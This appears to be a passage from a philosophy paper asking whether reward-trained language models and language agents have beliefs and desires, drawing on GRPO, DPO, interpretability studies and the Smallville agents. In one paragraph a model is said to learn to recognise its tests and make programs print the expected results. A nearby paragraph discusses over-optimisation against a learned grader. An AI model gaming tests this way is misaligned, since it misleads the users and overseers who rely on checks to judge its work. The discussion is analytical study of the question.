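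*Learning Without Critics?* (2025) points out that GRPO cannot assign credit to particular steps within an answer. If a model opens a right answer with a pointless compliment and later checks its arithmetic, both steps get a weight of +1. But if it opens a wrong answer with the same compliment, the compliment gets −1, and the two updates roughly cancel. Checking the arithmetic will appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so training makes it more likely over many questions. Training can therefore select for the checking and not the compliment, unless the two always occur together.

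*DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each. The trained model solved 88.2% of GSM8K, a set of school problems, and 51.7% of MATH, a harder set. It also improved on tests outside its reward training, including tests in Chinese. Engineers who later use such a model have a frozen policy with no critic.

### From predicting to acting

In 2022 Butlin concluded that models trained only to predict text are not agents. When people use such a model, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so it would benefit from choosing tokens for their later effects. But it could not learn to do this in pretraining, because its predictions didn't affect what came next. Butlin mentioned that engineers were fine-tuning some models by reward but did not assess them separately.

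Butlin's criteria seem to imply that reward training can make a difference to whether a language model is an agent. Under GRPO, the model continues text that it has written itself, and the reward depends on the completed text. Writing out the steps of a calculation makes the later tokens more likely to be right, and reward strengthens the habit because it has this effect. Butlin counts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency, although it learns only from the total reward that follows each action, much as GRPO does.

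However, we could treat the whole answer as a single action. The model would then resemble the lever program, which isn't an agent by Butlin's criteria. He says something similar about translation programs that compare whole sentences before producing any output. But a language model trained with GRPO produces its tokens one at a time and has to work with what it has already written. Treating each token as an action explains why the model learns to write out its working, which is a good reason to treat it that way. The case for doing so is even clearer if the model runs programs or searches for documents and receives the results before it continues.

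In direct preference optimisation (DPO), engineers collect pairs of answers in advance and train the model to favour the better one in each pair. The model's outputs during training don't affect which examples it is trained on next. By Butlin's criteria, DPO therefore looks more like supervised learning than reinforcement learning, even if the resulting model behaves just like one trained by GRPO.

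### States that predict success

A policy without a critic may still contain states that estimate how well it is doing. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes on the activity in one layer to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, before it had written any of the answer. The predictions were only moderately accurate, but they were about as accurate when the probe used less than 1% of the layer's neurons, which the paper calls value neurons. Xu and colleagues also found neurons whose activity tracked changes in the model's chance of success from one paragraph to the next, as a prediction error would.

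To test whether value neurons matter, they set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and gave the model mathematical problems. These are the averages for four layers:

| Neurons set to zero | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons that best predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

In the one layer where factual recall was also tested, removing value neurons roughly halved the number of mathematical problems the model solved but hardly affected recall.

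Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activity. In one layer, removing neurons chosen by a general measure of importance also lowered the model's score by 27 percentage points. The experiment shows that the model's reasoning depends on value neurons. It doesn't show that this is because they represent the model's chance of success, or that reward training produced them. Two models given different reward training had many of the same value neurons, but both came from the same pretrained model.

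*The Value Axis* (2026) provides better evidence of how a model uses such a state. It identifies a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to being on the right track. Pushing the activity one way along this direction made the model persist with its current approach, and pushing it the other way made the model go back and try something else. This also changed the model's answer when researchers asked whether its partial solution would turn out to be correct.

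This state behaves like a belief that things are going well. A person who believes a proof is working continues with it because they want a proof, but that belief is not itself a desire for one. To test whether the state depends on the model's goal, we could ask the model for a deliberately faulty proof to use in a lesson. If the state rose as the faulty proof took shape, it would represent progress towards the current goal. If it fell, it would represent the proof's correctness, whatever the model's goal.

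*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to make a model more successful by shifting its activations in directions associated with correct answers. Seven ways of choosing the direction changed what the model wrote, but none consistently improved its success on new questions. The tests were small, but this is what we would expect if the states are descriptive, because changing a state that indicates success can change what the model does without making it more successful.

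### A preference, a reward or an instruction

If these states are more like beliefs, we have to look elsewhere for a desire. One candidate is a standing preference acquired in training. In *The Value Axis*, researchers used DPO to train models to prefer a particular word from a list, such as "grapefruit". This raised the internal value that the models assigned to the word. When the word appeared in an unrelated programming problem, the models could also give less justification for their solutions, as they did when researchers pushed them towards high value.

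The training favoured writing the word "grapefruit", not obtaining a grapefruit, so on the selected-effect account any desire here is a desire to write the word. The effect on programming has no function, because training never favoured it, and is more like a false belief that the work is going well.

A standing preference should at least produce consistent choices. We could offer a model many pairs of options, vary their wording and order, and see whether one ranking predicts its choices, as it largely did for Brown and Young's maze networks. If the ranking changes when the options swap places, the test has measured a habit of picking the first option. But even perfect consistency wouldn't show that reward produced the preference, since the consistency may come from the texts the model learned from. It also wouldn't determine what the preference is for. If a model always chooses the more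 polite reply, its preference might be for politeness, the user's comfort or a rater's approval, and if the three always went together in training, the model's history may not determine which it is either.

The model might instead want the reward. Suppose a model earns reward when its program passes a set of tests, and it learns to recognise the tests and have the program print the expected results. Programs that solve the problem and programs that only print the expected results both earned reward by passing the tests, so the selected-effect account suggests that the model's behaviour is for passing tests. By that standard, the cheating program succeeds, whatever the designers intended. This does not show that the model wants reward as such, for the reasons Turner gives about simpler learners.

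To find out whether a model wants to pass tests or wants reward, we could tell it that today the grader will reward programs that fail. A model that wants to pass tests should keep writing programs that pass, while one that wants reward should write a program that fails. The experiment makes sense for a language model because, as Turner allows, it may know about rewards and graders before it receives any reward. But a model might write a failing program because it took what it was told as a request for one, so the experimenters would need to make clear that the user still wants a working program.

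High reward in training is poor evidence of a desire for reward. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty for departing from the earlier model as a way to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy raises its score from a learned grader without giving better answers. A policy can do this by acquiring habits that the grader scores too highly. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, an addition to the model, itself trained by reward, earned more reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random change of the same size. What it had learned was of little use on those tasks, whereas an aim to get reward should apply to any task that offers reward.

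Whyte's account gives even less support to the claim that the model desires reward. Under GRPO, the reward changes the weights after the answer is complete, and the model never receives it as an input, so no state of the model could end because the reward had arrived. The model does stop writing when it has given an answer, but it stops after wrong answers too.

The goal in a prompt is a more promising candidate because it can change while the model's knowledge stays the same. If you ask for the cheapest route to Lisbon and then for the fastest, the same information about trains and flights leads to different answers. Success semantics needs this separation between goal and knowledge, which the maze network lacked.

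Even if nobody has given the model this instruction before, the instruction's content could be a derived function, like that of a bee dance with a new combination of direction and distance. In training, people or programs rewarded the model when the results matched the instructions. If that is why it now responds to instructions as it does, the same rule for matching results to instructions gives a new instruction its satisfaction condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly suggest that training a model to follow instructions may give its states functions that involve the world, since many instructions are satisfied only if something outside the text is a certain way.

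They also suggest that a model can acquire a temporary function from examples in its prompt, such as the colour words and their codes. They count this as learning because some research has found that processing the examples has an effect equivalent to adjusting the weights. But the model usually tries nothing out and receives no reward while it processes the examples, so it is simpler to treat the function as derived. The general ability to continue from examples has a history, and each new task gets its function from that ability.

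It is less clear that an instruction gives the model a desire of its own. Perhaps the model has one standing desire, to do what users ask, and merely believes that this user wants to get to Lisbon. We can apply Papineau's test, which is whether we would still pursue a result if it led to nothing further. If the user says that the trip is off and the model stops looking for flights, finding a route was only a means of helping the user. If the model keeps looking, we would more readily say that it wanted to find a route.

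### Agents with written desires

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some systems built around language models have desires. Their main example is a group of language agents that live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a memory stream, a file in English that contains its observations and plans, along with a description of its job, relationships and goals. A program passes the relevant sentences to a language model, which writes a plan for the day. The agent acts on this plan and can revise it as things happen.

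One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident of the town, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the agent's desire with the sentence in its file that states the goal, and its beliefs with the sentences that describe how things are.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agent has desires according to two popular kinds of theory. According to dispositionalists such as Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour, and those conversations are hard to make sense of without mentioning the party. Some theories also require a disposition to feel pleasure, which the agent may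 lack, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act from duty without enjoying it.

With these arguments, it is easier to show that the agent has desires than to show what those desires are about. Stalnaker defines desire in terms of true belief and belief in terms of satisfied desire, so his definitions don't settle whether the animal at the fork wants food or water. We don't notice this problem in Smallville because the goal is an English sentence and we already know what "party" means. A desire-first account can't use our understanding of English to explain the content of the agent's goal, just as it can't use it to explain the content of the octopus's messages.

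The agent does meet one requirement better than the networks in mazes. Someone could replace the sentence about the party with a goal of spending the day alone and leave the rest of the file unchanged. The agent could then use its information about where its neighbours would be to avoid them. A sentence recording that information would guide different actions under different goals, so we could compare those actions to work out what the sentence is about.

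The comparison still needs an account of what makes the goal a goal of having a party. The language model may have learned from human writing how people who want a party behave, and continued the story accordingly. Its output would then have the function of matching what people write, and the party would be a side effect. Or training may have rewarded the model for achieving the goals people set it, in which case the sentence could have the derived function of bringing about a party. The agent might send the same invitations either way, so to tell the two cases apart we would have to look at how the model was trained.

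It is also unclear what has the desire. The sentence about the party is in a file, the states that interpret it are in the language model, and neither would produce a plan for a party without the program that connects them. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this problem for systems that combine models with memory and tools, and suggest that different components may get their content from different histories. In Smallville, the language model has a history of training, but the file was new when the simulation began. If the sentence has a derived function, that function comes from the model that responds to it, and the sentence would lose the function if someone connected the file to a model with no history of acting on such sentences.
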